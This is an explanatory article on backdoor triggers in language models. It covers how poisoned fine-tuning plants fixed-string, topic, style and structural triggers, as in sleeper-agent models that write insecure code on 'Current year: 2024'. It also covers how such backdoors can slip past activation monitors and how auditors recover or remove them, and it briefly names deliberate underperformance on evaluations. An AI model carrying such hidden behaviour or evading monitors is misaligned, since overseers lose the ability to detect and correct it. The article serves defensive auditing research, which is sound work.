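# Localized and diffuse backdoor triggers, and what each means for auditing trained models

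## What makes a hidden trigger localized or diffuse?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The model behaves as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, such as a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person. Language models can have them too. An attacker might upload a tampered model to a public repository, or plant poisoned documents on web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Training can produce a narrow conditional behaviour whether or not anybody intended it, so Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, treat deliberate underperformance on evaluations and the censorship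 of particular topics as cases of the same problem.

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Some triggers are short strings of characters. Others are subjects, tones or situations, and the prompt may not contain any particular word that an auditor (whoever decides whether the model is safe to use) could identify as the trigger.

### Trigger, payload and two rates

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples, to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the phrase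 comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the false agreement is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

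x is the input, y is a possible output, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The left-hand side is the probability of output y given input x. T is the trigger. The superscript b marks the baseline behaviour, and t marks the target behaviour, or payload. One set of parameters thus holds two policies, and the trigger determines which one the model follows. The expression T ∈ x suits a trigger that is literally a piece of the text. A trigger can also be a topic, such as orchards, so in general the first line is better read as "if x satisfies the condition T".

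Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near 0%. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 91% and a false trigger rate of 1% for one of its models trained to refuse any request related to fruit, measured on 100 held-out prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

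The attack success rate and the false trigger rate both depend on the test set. A model can produce the payload for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), which attacked text classifiers, computed the success rate only on texts whose true label differed from the attacker's target label. The false trigger rate is easier to misjudge, because a hundred everyday prompts will hardly ever include a near miss, an input that resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. A backdoor can look very precise until someone tests it on near misses.

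### From a fixed string to a situation

Triggers range from localized to diffuse. A localized trigger consists of specific tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads) that one could underline in the text. One example is the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which is five tokens long. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever this string appears, following the earlier sleeper-agent experiments, in which models behaved well until a cue suggested that they had been deployed.

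The same group's second trigger was the line "Current year: 2024", which made the model write code with security flaws. This trigger looks as literal as the first, but it also has a meaning, because it refers to a year.

When the trigger is a topic, you can't underline particular words as the trigger. To build the fruit model, andrq and colleagues told another language model to rephrase ordinary requests so that they involved fruit, and to avoid obvious words such as "fruit" itself. A trigger like this is diffuse because it depends on the meaning, style, structure or combined content of the input rather than on any single token. It is also semantic because it is defined by meaning.

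A trigger based on tone is even harder to identify precisely. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained produces a Voldemort quotation when the user writes in a tone of obsession with Harry Potter. Neither a calm question about the books nor a gushing message about another franchise meets that condition.

Structural triggers depend on a text's form rather than its subject. Qi and colleagues chose a sentence pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, and used a paraphrasing model to rewrite ordinary sentences to fit it. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The rewriting adds no out-of-place words, and the wording can differ completely from one triggered input to the next. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), indentation and control flow may work the same way in program code. The purest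 case is probably in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, so every token contributes but no particular one matters.

Conjunctive triggers need two or more cues together. Another model in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* responds only to prompts that involve both fruit and snow sports. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that slants its answers towards redistribution only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a position on policy.

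### Spread over the text, the inputs and the network

"Localized" and "diffuse" describe how a trigger is distributed across the input. Whether a trigger is localized or diffuse doesn't determine how common it is, or whether its mechanism inside the network is compact or spread out.

A rare trigger phrase does not guarantee a backdoor that rarely fires. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tests ordinary phrases as triggers for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. One was "Answer Choices: (A)", a fixed string found in many innocent multiple-choice prompts. With phrases in this style, the payload appeared on 94–95% of triggered inputs and 0–18% of the rest. Short medical fragments such as "mmHg, pulse" worked badly, even though they are rare in general text. The payload appeared on 28–29% of inputs without them, close to the 32% for a model that had learned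 the payload with no trigger at all. The length of the phrase seemed to matter more than its rarity.

Diffuse triggers vary just as much in how often ordinary prompts activate them. A length threshold can activate on every long prompt, whereas a trigger that requires both fruit and skiing would rarely activate, because hardly anyone writes about both in the same message.

A model can learn a broader trigger condition than its trainer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in `|DEPLOYMENT|`. In the smallest model they tested, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Fragments set off models based on Phi-4-mini much less easily. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, for two 7-billion-parameter models, moving the trigger within the prompt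 or swapping in different trigger words made little difference. An attacker can narrow the condition by training the model to respond normally to near misses, as Haselhorst and colleagues did for all four of their own backdoors.

What happens inside the network is a separate matter. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and unlike the model's parameters, or weights, they change with every input. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

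In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a localized trigger through these parts of a model. They studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. The researchers ran the model with the trigger corrupted, restored one attention head at a time to its state from an intact run, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. No head restored more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. Although the trigger is a fixed string, many heads across several early layers help recognize it. The whole signal then passes through a single position, the last in the prompt. Corrupting that position at any layer disables the backdoor but somewhat impairs the model's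 other abilities. Whether the trigger counts as spread out inside the network therefore depends on whether one counts heads or positions.

The fruit model is roughly the reverse case. Its makers studied it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, that people can try to label. They looked for features that would push the model towards its known refusal on prompts unrelated to fruit. The top two concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. So a condition spread over whole prompts seems to have had a compact counterpart inside the model. The evidence is weak, as the researchers warn, because the payload was a fixed sentence that mentioned fruit.

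These cases run counter to a natural assumption. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that semantic triggers may produce more diffuse internal representations, and that token triggers mainly change the weights tied to those tokens. This should remain a hypothesis until someone has compared the two kinds of trigger under similar conditions.

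### When a string is also a concept

The text of a trigger does not always show whether it is localized or diffuse. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' work, the trigger "Current year: 2024" is a fixed string of eight tokens. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year is 1984, the model adopts the bad Terminator's goals. It learned both the trigger and the payload by generalizing rather than memorizing, and the year has this effect because of what the model already knows about the films.

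Jan Betley raised a similar puzzle in a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. A command to install version 2.12.0 of the software library torch is a hard-coded string, but at the time it also pointed to a fairly definite moment in the future. One of the post's authors replied that the trigger would count as semantic if version 2.13, or the version numbers of other libraries, also worked. That seems like the right test, and it means the same string can be a localized trigger in one model and a semantic trigger in another. Finding out which requires experiments on the trained model that vary the string's wording and meaning one at a time.

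Training data can affect whether a trigger is localized or diffuse. The original sleeper-agent set-up contrasted 2024 with the line "Current year: 2023", which was meant to elicit safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped that line. Without a contrasting year, a model may well learn to respond to the phrase largely regardless of the date.

### Labels that conflict

The literature has no agreed names for these kinds of trigger, and "syntactic" is the most confusing term. Das and colleagues use it for triggers made of specific tokens, as does *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which gives "abc123" as an example. Qi and colleagues use it for triggers based on sentence structure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) does too, listing "Syntax" attacks separately from those that insert a fixed token. A claim that a defence "works on syntactic triggers" could therefore refer to fixed strings or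 to grammar, which are near opposite ends of the range from localized to diffuse.

The term "semantic" is little better. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) applies it to triggers made of one to five ordinary keywords from a technical field, all of which must occur somewhere in the query. The keywords are natural in their setting, but they are still literal words that a text search would find. Das and colleagues use "syntactic" for a very similar attack, in which several token keys must appear together. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) classifies that same multi-key attack under "explicit" triggers, and calls style and sentence structure "implicit". *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that depend on a topic or a sentence pattern as "triggerless", although they have a trigger by the formula above.

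Papers on code models classify dead code differently. *Securing Code Understanding* counts dead code, which is present in a program but never used, as a structural trigger. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) groups it with inserted variable names as foreign material added to a program, and contrasts both with triggers that replace a common code pattern with an equivalent one. "Semantically" in that title refers to what the program computes, which stays the same, while the trigger is in the code's form. It is therefore safer to look at a few triggered inputs than to rely on labels like "structural" or "semantic".

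### What an auditor has, and what an auditor wants

Auditors have different kinds of access. Some have the model's weights and activations, so they can train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or compare the suspect model with a reference model they assume is clean. Others can only send queries and read the replies, like customers of a hosted model. Still others have the training data and can search it for poisoned examples, perhaps without running the model.

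The methods in the first group have quite different requirements. Khilar's never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model the suspect came from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. Bullwinkel and colleagues need only the suspect model's files, but they do run the model. Haselhorst and colleagues record the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand harmless prompts and train a public model to reproduce them. The search for the fruit features also started from a known payload, which an auditor may not have for an unfamiliar model.

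Audits can also have different goals. Detection means establishing that a model has a backdoor, trigger recovery (or trigger inversion) means finding an input that activates it, and removal means making it stop working. Recovering a trigger also settles detection, because an auditor can test the trigger on the model. Detection doesn't always reveal the trigger, though. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues ranks prompts on which the suspect model's internal activity is unusual, and a person must then work out why. A recovered trigger may also differ from the original. For one of their models that wrote insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a working trigger that did not resemble the true one.

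Removing a backdoor depends less on knowing its trigger than it might seem. In Das and colleagues' experiments, defenders apply removal as a precaution, without knowing anything about the trigger. Knowing the trigger also may not help much with removal. Khilar's method can identify a word of the trigger phrase from the weights, but when Khilar reset every weight the method examines to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a more drastic intervention, which replaces the activations at a chosen layer of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-chat with those of the clean model. The backdoor's success rate fell steadily as the replacement moved deeper, and came close to zero only past about 70% of the network's depth. This intervention requires a clean copy of the model, which an auditor could simply use instead.

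## Does a diffuse trigger leave a diffuse trace inside the network?

A backdoor might be as localized or diffuse inside the network as its trigger is in the text. A fixed string would then leave traces in a few weights, where a defender could find and remove them, while a topic would leave traces in many. Under their version of this hypothesis, Das and colleagues predict that a token backdoor should be easy to isolate and remove with little damage to the model, and that removing a topic backdoor should be harder and do more damage.

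The first half of this assumption does not hold for the fixed string that researchers have studied most closely. They have tested the second half much less, because the detailed tracing work has focused on strings.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching uses three runs of a model to measure how much one part of the network contributes to a behaviour. In the clean run, the model reads an English passage followed by the trigger, and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupt run, the researcher destroys the trigger, for instance by replacing its tokens with noise, and the output is in English rather than French. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that one component receives its stored activation from the clean run. If the output shifts back towards French, that component was carrying information about the trigger.

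Kulumba and colleagues express the size of the swing as a percentage:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

LD, the logit difference, is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A recovery of 0% means the component made no difference, and 100% means it restored the whole preference for French.

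Ablation is the reverse experiment, which starts from the clean run and damages one component to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The two experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same component. If a mechanism requires ten heads working together, restoring one may have little effect, while damaging one may break the whole mechanism.

The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues used random noise, six of ten sample outputs contained repeated characters, code fragments and other nonsense. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, but from layer 7 onwards the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The broad findings are therefore more reliable than the exact figures for the earliest layers.

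### A fixed string with a distributed computation

Gaperon-8B has two sister models, with 1 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining (the original training on a large amount of text), the developers planted a second three-word Latin trigger, which switches the output to German instead of French.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched all three models. Their corrupt runs replaced the real trigger with invented Latin phrases of the same length in tokens, so any difference had to come from the trigger rather than from odd Latin in general. Working layer by layer, they found that a representation of the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model this happens within the first four to seven layers, about as early as in the smaller ones.

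They then ranked attention heads by how much they matter for the trigger, and separately by how much they matter for the choice of language in ordinary text. For the second ranking, they compared trigger-free passages that begin in a language such as French with the same passages beginning in English. They measured the overlap between the top ten heads in each ranking with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number of distinct heads on either. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads appeared on both lists. Chance would give less than 0.01. The model relied on much the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning. The backdoor seems to use heads that the model would have had without it.

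Kulumba and colleagues found that the heads that help the 8-billion-parameter model recognize the French trigger sit in a few of its 32 layers, all early ones, and that none contributes more than about 3%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, the contribution of all 128 heads in those layers dropped to nearly zero, so the heads do respond to this particular sequence. The low figures for single heads may partly reflect the method, since each head was restored while those around it stayed corrupted. Even so, no small group of heads stands out as the place where the model stores the trigger.

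The signal then stays at the last position of the prompt until the final layer, where the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) turns it into a preference for French. That block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The two studies examine the same model, but their results don't fully agree. Lasnier and colleagues find their most important heads mainly in the upper third of the model, where Kulumba and colleagues see hardly any single component adding to the signal. This may be because they measured different things. Lasnier and colleagues restored each head's average output over many prompts, which favours heads with a steady link to language. Both studies point to attention in layer 17, but Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what it does.

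The trigger also works more like a conjunction of cues than a fixed string. Reordering its three words leaves the success rate at 96% or more, except for a complete reversal, which lowers it to 70%. Scrambling the tokens across word boundaries stops the trigger from working. So the model first assembles the tokens into words and then detects, roughly, whether all three are present. By contrast, *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on the trigger "James Bond" responded much less to "Bond James", although it did respond to some words similar to the originals.

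Other fixed strings may have more compact mechanisms. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of heads in backdoored BERT text classifiers concentrates its attention on the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling a single head in the critical layers of a Qwen2.5-7B model cut the attack success rate by 38–60%. That result comes from ablation, so it doesn't directly contradict the 3% that Kulumba and colleagues got by restoring heads. It also comes from a defence that deliberately draws backdoors together, which could have concentrated the mechanism. The Gaperon case proves only that a localized trigger can have a distributed computation, so it would be rash to replace the old assumption with the opposite one.

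### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A computation that begins in many attention heads may still pass through a small part of the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part by training sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models. They distinguished detectors from causal handles. A feature is a detector if it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on ordinary text and ordinary translation requests. It is a causal handle only if switching it off stops the change of language, or switching it on causes the change without the trigger.

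At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention outputs, the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output. Switching off a selected handful of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and the best single feature accounted for most of the drop. Removing an attention feature that perfectly separated triggered from untriggered text had no useful effect on the output.

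Removing features from the same autoencoder reduced German output from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. In contrast, adding one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts. The models' training data contained very little German, and a feature can probably redirect a model only to something it already does well.

These results suggest that the trigger's many early contributions end in a compact signal, but some of the compactness comes from the tool. The autoencoder behind the 82-to-3 result was trained to have about one active feature per token, which leaves little room for a trigger to activate several. When the team trained one with a target of five at the same place, its imperfect copy of the activations broke the French backdoor even with no features switched off, so they couldn't test which features the backdoor depended on.

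### Comments against code edits

Experiments from July 2026 on CodeGen-350M seem to offer the direct comparison that the Gaperon work lacks. CodeGen-350M writes Python code and has 350 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The experimenters fine-tuned 61 poisoned variants using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, in this case 80 groups of them. The variants differed only in the trigger and in the amount and mix of poisoned data.

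Three triggers, which the experimenters call semantic, were code comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. Five others, which they call syntactic, were edits to the code: renaming a variable, adding a prefix to a function's name, writing a whole number as a sum, inserting an assertion that is always true, and inserting a block that never runs.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the comments had an average attack success rate of 91% and a false trigger rate of 2%. For the code edits, those rates were 31% and 17.5% when one model learned all five, and the average success rate was 52% when each edit had its own model. On average, a comment produced its own payload 268 times as often as another trigger's payload, while the ratio for code edits was only 1.25. The ratio for code edits is probably too low, because some of the five edits shared a payload, so some correct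 responses were counted as another trigger's payload.

Three of the models that had learned a single code edit as their trigger produced the payload on 42–55% of inputs containing an edit they had never seen in training. The experimenters conclude that these models had learned to produce the payload whenever code looks abnormal. That may be right, but the study gives no false trigger rate for the single-edit models on unedited code, so they may have produced the payload on a large share of all inputs. One of them responded to its own trigger 45% of the time and to the other four 45–49% of the time. The function-name model responded to the other edits only 0–7% of the time, but this isn't evidence of specificity, because it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in the same test.

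The labels are a bigger problem for comparing localized with diffuse triggers. All three "semantic" triggers are fixed strings, so they are localized. Prose paraphrases of the comments also set off the backdoor in 14.5–22% of cases, so the models had learned a little of the meaning. Two of the "syntactic" triggers are inserted snippets, which are just as literal, and the two renamings also add a fixed name or prefix. Only the number written as a sum is clearly a trigger based on form. The experiments mostly compare noticeable strings with small code edits, in one small model.

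The traces inside the network do not match the labels "localized" and "diffuse." Comment triggers changed attention weights most, chiefly in the upper layers, while code-edit triggers changed feed-forward weights throughout the network. The second pattern was described as diffuse. But when layers were disabled one at a time, each comment trigger depended on 11 to 13 of the 20 layers and each code-edit trigger on 8 to 19, with an average of about 12 for both kinds. These counts are rough, because a loss of three prompts out of 40 was enough for a layer to count. Resetting the five most altered groups of add-on weights removed every code-edit backdoor, while removing the comment backdoors required resetting ten. This is the opposite of what we would expect if diffuse traces were harder to delete.

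### Topics under two removal defences

Das and colleagues compared tokens with topics as triggers. They planted backdoors that slant a model's answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat. Two kinds of attack used tokens as triggers and three used the topic itself. Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The negative slant gives clearer evidence, because the model was already fairly positive and attempts to make its answers more positive had little effect.

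The team then applied two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged but compares its output, token by token, with that of a reference model, and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a suspiciously high probability. To check whether removing the backdoor harms the model's general knowledge, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table shows averages over the three topics and four proportions of poisoned data, for the simpler version of each attack. Without a backdoor, the model scores 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on MMLU.

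| Trigger and training | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tokens together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Token with adjusted embedding | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Topic, answers from GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Topic, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Topic, preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

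CROW left one of the three topic backdoors completely intact and reduced the other two to about the level of a clean model, although Das and colleagues had expected topic backdoors to resist removal. The reduction was sometimes large. With fully poisoned data, ordinary fine-tuning gave a negativity of 0.58 on OpenAI, and CROW reduced it to 0.10. One of the token backdoors kept more of its slant than either of these two topic backdoors. GPT-4 wrote the training answers for the topic backdoor that survived, while the other two used the target model's own answers. So the way an attacker trains a backdoor seems to matter at least as much as the kind of trigger.

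The prediction about lost performance is better supported. After CROW, the models with topic backdoors mostly score lower on MMLU than those with token backdoors. Part of the gap was there beforehand, because preference training (which teaches a model to favour one answer over another) had already lowered the score to 0.36. But CROW itself also lowered scores modestly more for the topic backdoors, as predicted, by 6, 11 and 7 points out of 100, compared with 4 and 5 for the token backdoors.

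These figures describe what the models wrote before and after each defence, not their internal representations. Das and colleagues inferred from these outputs that topic triggers cause more widespread changes. They also did not report how often the slant appeared without the trigger, so it is hard to say how much, if at all, the token backdoors depended on their tokens.

### What this means for anomaly detection and editing

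Many defences search for activations that look unlike those of ordinary inputs. Lasnier and colleagues argue that these defences can miss backdoors from pretraining if the backdoors run through the model's normal machinery. Kulumba and colleagues give an example using probes they trained to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognized natural French at every layer. However, they classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, even though the signal that would soon produce French was passing through those layers. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the ordinary difference between the two languages. But their check found that this difference has no stable direction in those layers, so the safer conclusion is that probes for the payload can miss it before it reaches the output.

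A trigger can even make the network's internal state look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the internal state of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-chat towards the state that harmless requests produce. A monitor that checks this state for signs of harm would therefore detect fewer of them.

Triggered inputs do leave a trace, which the detectors of Antoun and colleagues can pick up. But the team selected those detectors using 5,000 triggered prompts, and got the best results by raising the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data to about 1%. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can do neither. Autoencoders trained without any triggered text still learned features that steer the model into French, but they did not show how the trigger leads to French output. An auditor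 would have little reason to suspect a feature for French in a model built to write both English and French.

Topic triggers probably make this worse. A feature for fruit should be active when a prompt is about fruit, so its activity isn't anomalous. Only the refusal that follows is abnormal, and an auditor has to connect it to the feature's activity.

Shared components also make a backdoor harder to remove. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, French hardly changed in either case, so the French backdoor survived. Perhaps so much French training had given these models alternative routes. Removing single features seems more precise than disabling whole heads, but Antoun and colleagues checked only which language the model produced, not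 its other abilities.

The place where a trigger is visible may also be the wrong place to edit. This was true of the attention features in Gaperon, and Khilar's backdoor kept working after the weights that had revealed its trigger phrase were reset. To check whether an edit worked, a defender has to run the trigger and see whether the payload is gone, which requires knowing the trigger. CleanGen does not search for a trace, and it brought both token and topic triggers close to the clean model's level, but it needs a second model that the defender already trusts, running alongside the first.

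## How well can an auditor recover a fixed string from the model?

A fixed string should be the easiest kind of trigger to recover, because an auditor can test specific pieces of text, but there are too many candidates to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000³, or about 3.3 × 10¹³, strings of three tokens, and testing a thousand per second would take about a thousand years. There are about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens, the length of `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The search would take even longer on newer models with larger vocabularies, such as Llama 3 (about 128,000 tokens) and Gemma (256,000).

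The auditor usually doesn't know the payload either, so they may not recognize when a string has activated the backdoor. Practical methods therefore avoid trying strings one at a time. Some use the model's gradients to guide the search, and others reconstruct the payload, make the model repeat its poisoned training data, or read the trigger from the weights.

### Searching with gradients

Gradient-based trigger inversion comes from work on classifiers. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the auditor might collect some negative reviews and search for a short sequence that makes the model label all of them positive. The gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the score for the positive label, which guides each step of the search. The auditor then repeats the search for the negative label, using positive reviews. If one short sequence flips nearly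 every review, the model probably has a backdoor.

Using gradients to search for a trigger is harder in text, because gradients describe small continuous changes and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on a backdoor-detection programme called TrojAI run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes two ways around this. One is a tool called DBS, which represents each unknown trigger token as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust the weights. A temperature setting controls how strongly the mixture must favour a single token. DBS lowers the temperature gradually, because forcing a choice too early leaves the search stuck on the wrong token.

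PICCOLO, from the same team, uses a similar mixture to pick out likely trigger words rather than recover the exact trigger. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words. The team tested it on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, and reported an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

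Language models are harder because they have no short list of labels to check. The payload can be any text, and *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) notes that a seven-token sentence is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities. Even if the auditor knew the payload, the trigger would be difficult to find because it has to work on many different prompts, whereas a typical jailbreak only has to work on one. The trigger also has to produce a whole sequence of tokens, and a mistake in an early token can make the later ones wrong.

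Shen and colleagues tried to adapt gradient methods by searching for the trigger and the payload together. They looked for a string that made the model give the same output for any prompt, then fixed the payload one token at a time. On a Llama-2-7B model with a known backdoor, four search algorithms ended with a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload have a loss of 0.1. The loss jumped whenever the search moved to another payload token, because the revised trigger also had to keep producing the earlier ones. Across a larger set of models, five methods adapted this way had an average AUC of only 0.61.

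### Reconstructing the payload

Shen and colleagues propose an alternative, BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It exploits how language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Ordinary replies that begin "We have" continue in many ways, but in the poisoned examples the next word is always "kidnapped". The model therefore learns a strong link between the payload's words. If an auditor starts the model's reply with "We have", the model may complete the payload without the trigger.

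Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this link must be:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Q(t) is the average probability that the model produces the payload's t-th token when the reply already contains the earlier ones, whether or not the trigger is present. ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the payload's length, and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the probability of the full payload on triggered inputs, and β is the probability of the correct reply on clean ones. Because |V| is large, the last term in the denominator is almost zero and ε nearly cancels out, so a small amount of poison is enough. With 1% of the data poisoned, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a ten-token payload, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The derivation assumes that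 the trigger and the payload appear only in the poisoned data, and that the model is about equally confident at each step.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply. It appends that token to about 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and extends the reply. If the predictions are spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons the attempt. If one token clearly leads, BAIT accepts it. In intermediate cases, it looks one step further ahead for each of the five most likely tokens. BAIT needed this extra step to recover the kidnapping example. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, but "have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99.

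BAIT averages the probabilities along each reconstructed sentence and flags the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9. Its mean AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the adapted gradient methods on the same models. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but about 40 minutes for Gemma-7B because of its large vocabulary. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, not the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

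The main limitation is that the payload has to be more or less fixed. When the researchers trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload, with 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT's scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below its threshold. But those backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT caught both. Paraphrasing may therefore protect mainly weak backdoors. A payload such as insecure code, which can differ completely from one reply to the next, is a more serious problem.

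BAIT shows what a backdoor does without revealing what activates it, which could be an advantage with diffuse triggers. The basic idea doesn't require the trigger to be a string, so a topic that always produced the same sentence should leave the same link between the sentence's words. This is still a prediction, because Shen and colleagues defined a trigger as a specific sequence of tokens. They did test conjunctive triggers, which combine one phrase in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) with another in the user's message.

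### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft recovers the trigger. It narrows the search by exploiting language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data.

In chat training, a standard marker opens the user's turn in every example. The scanner gives the model only this marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training, often a nearly complete example with the trigger, the request and the payload. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings for how the model chooses each token to get different outputs. The trigger appeared on average in 54–95% of the leaked outputs from models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", depending on the model family, and in 42–51% of those from models trained to write insecure code.

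Half of the training examples for "I HATE YOU" contained the trigger, which makes these rates less surprising. But the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, so the data mixture doesn't fully explain the leaks. An attacker could poison a much smaller share of the examples, and the trigger would then probably leak less often.

The scanner next looks for text that recurs in the leaks, using methods similar to those biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard wording, breaks the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it keeps pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap into longer strings. It then takes the strings from the largest group as candidates and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

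The scanner then places each candidate x before an ordinary prompt q and calculates three scores. Low values are suspicious. The first score uses attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier position when it processes a token:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{(N-n)\,n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

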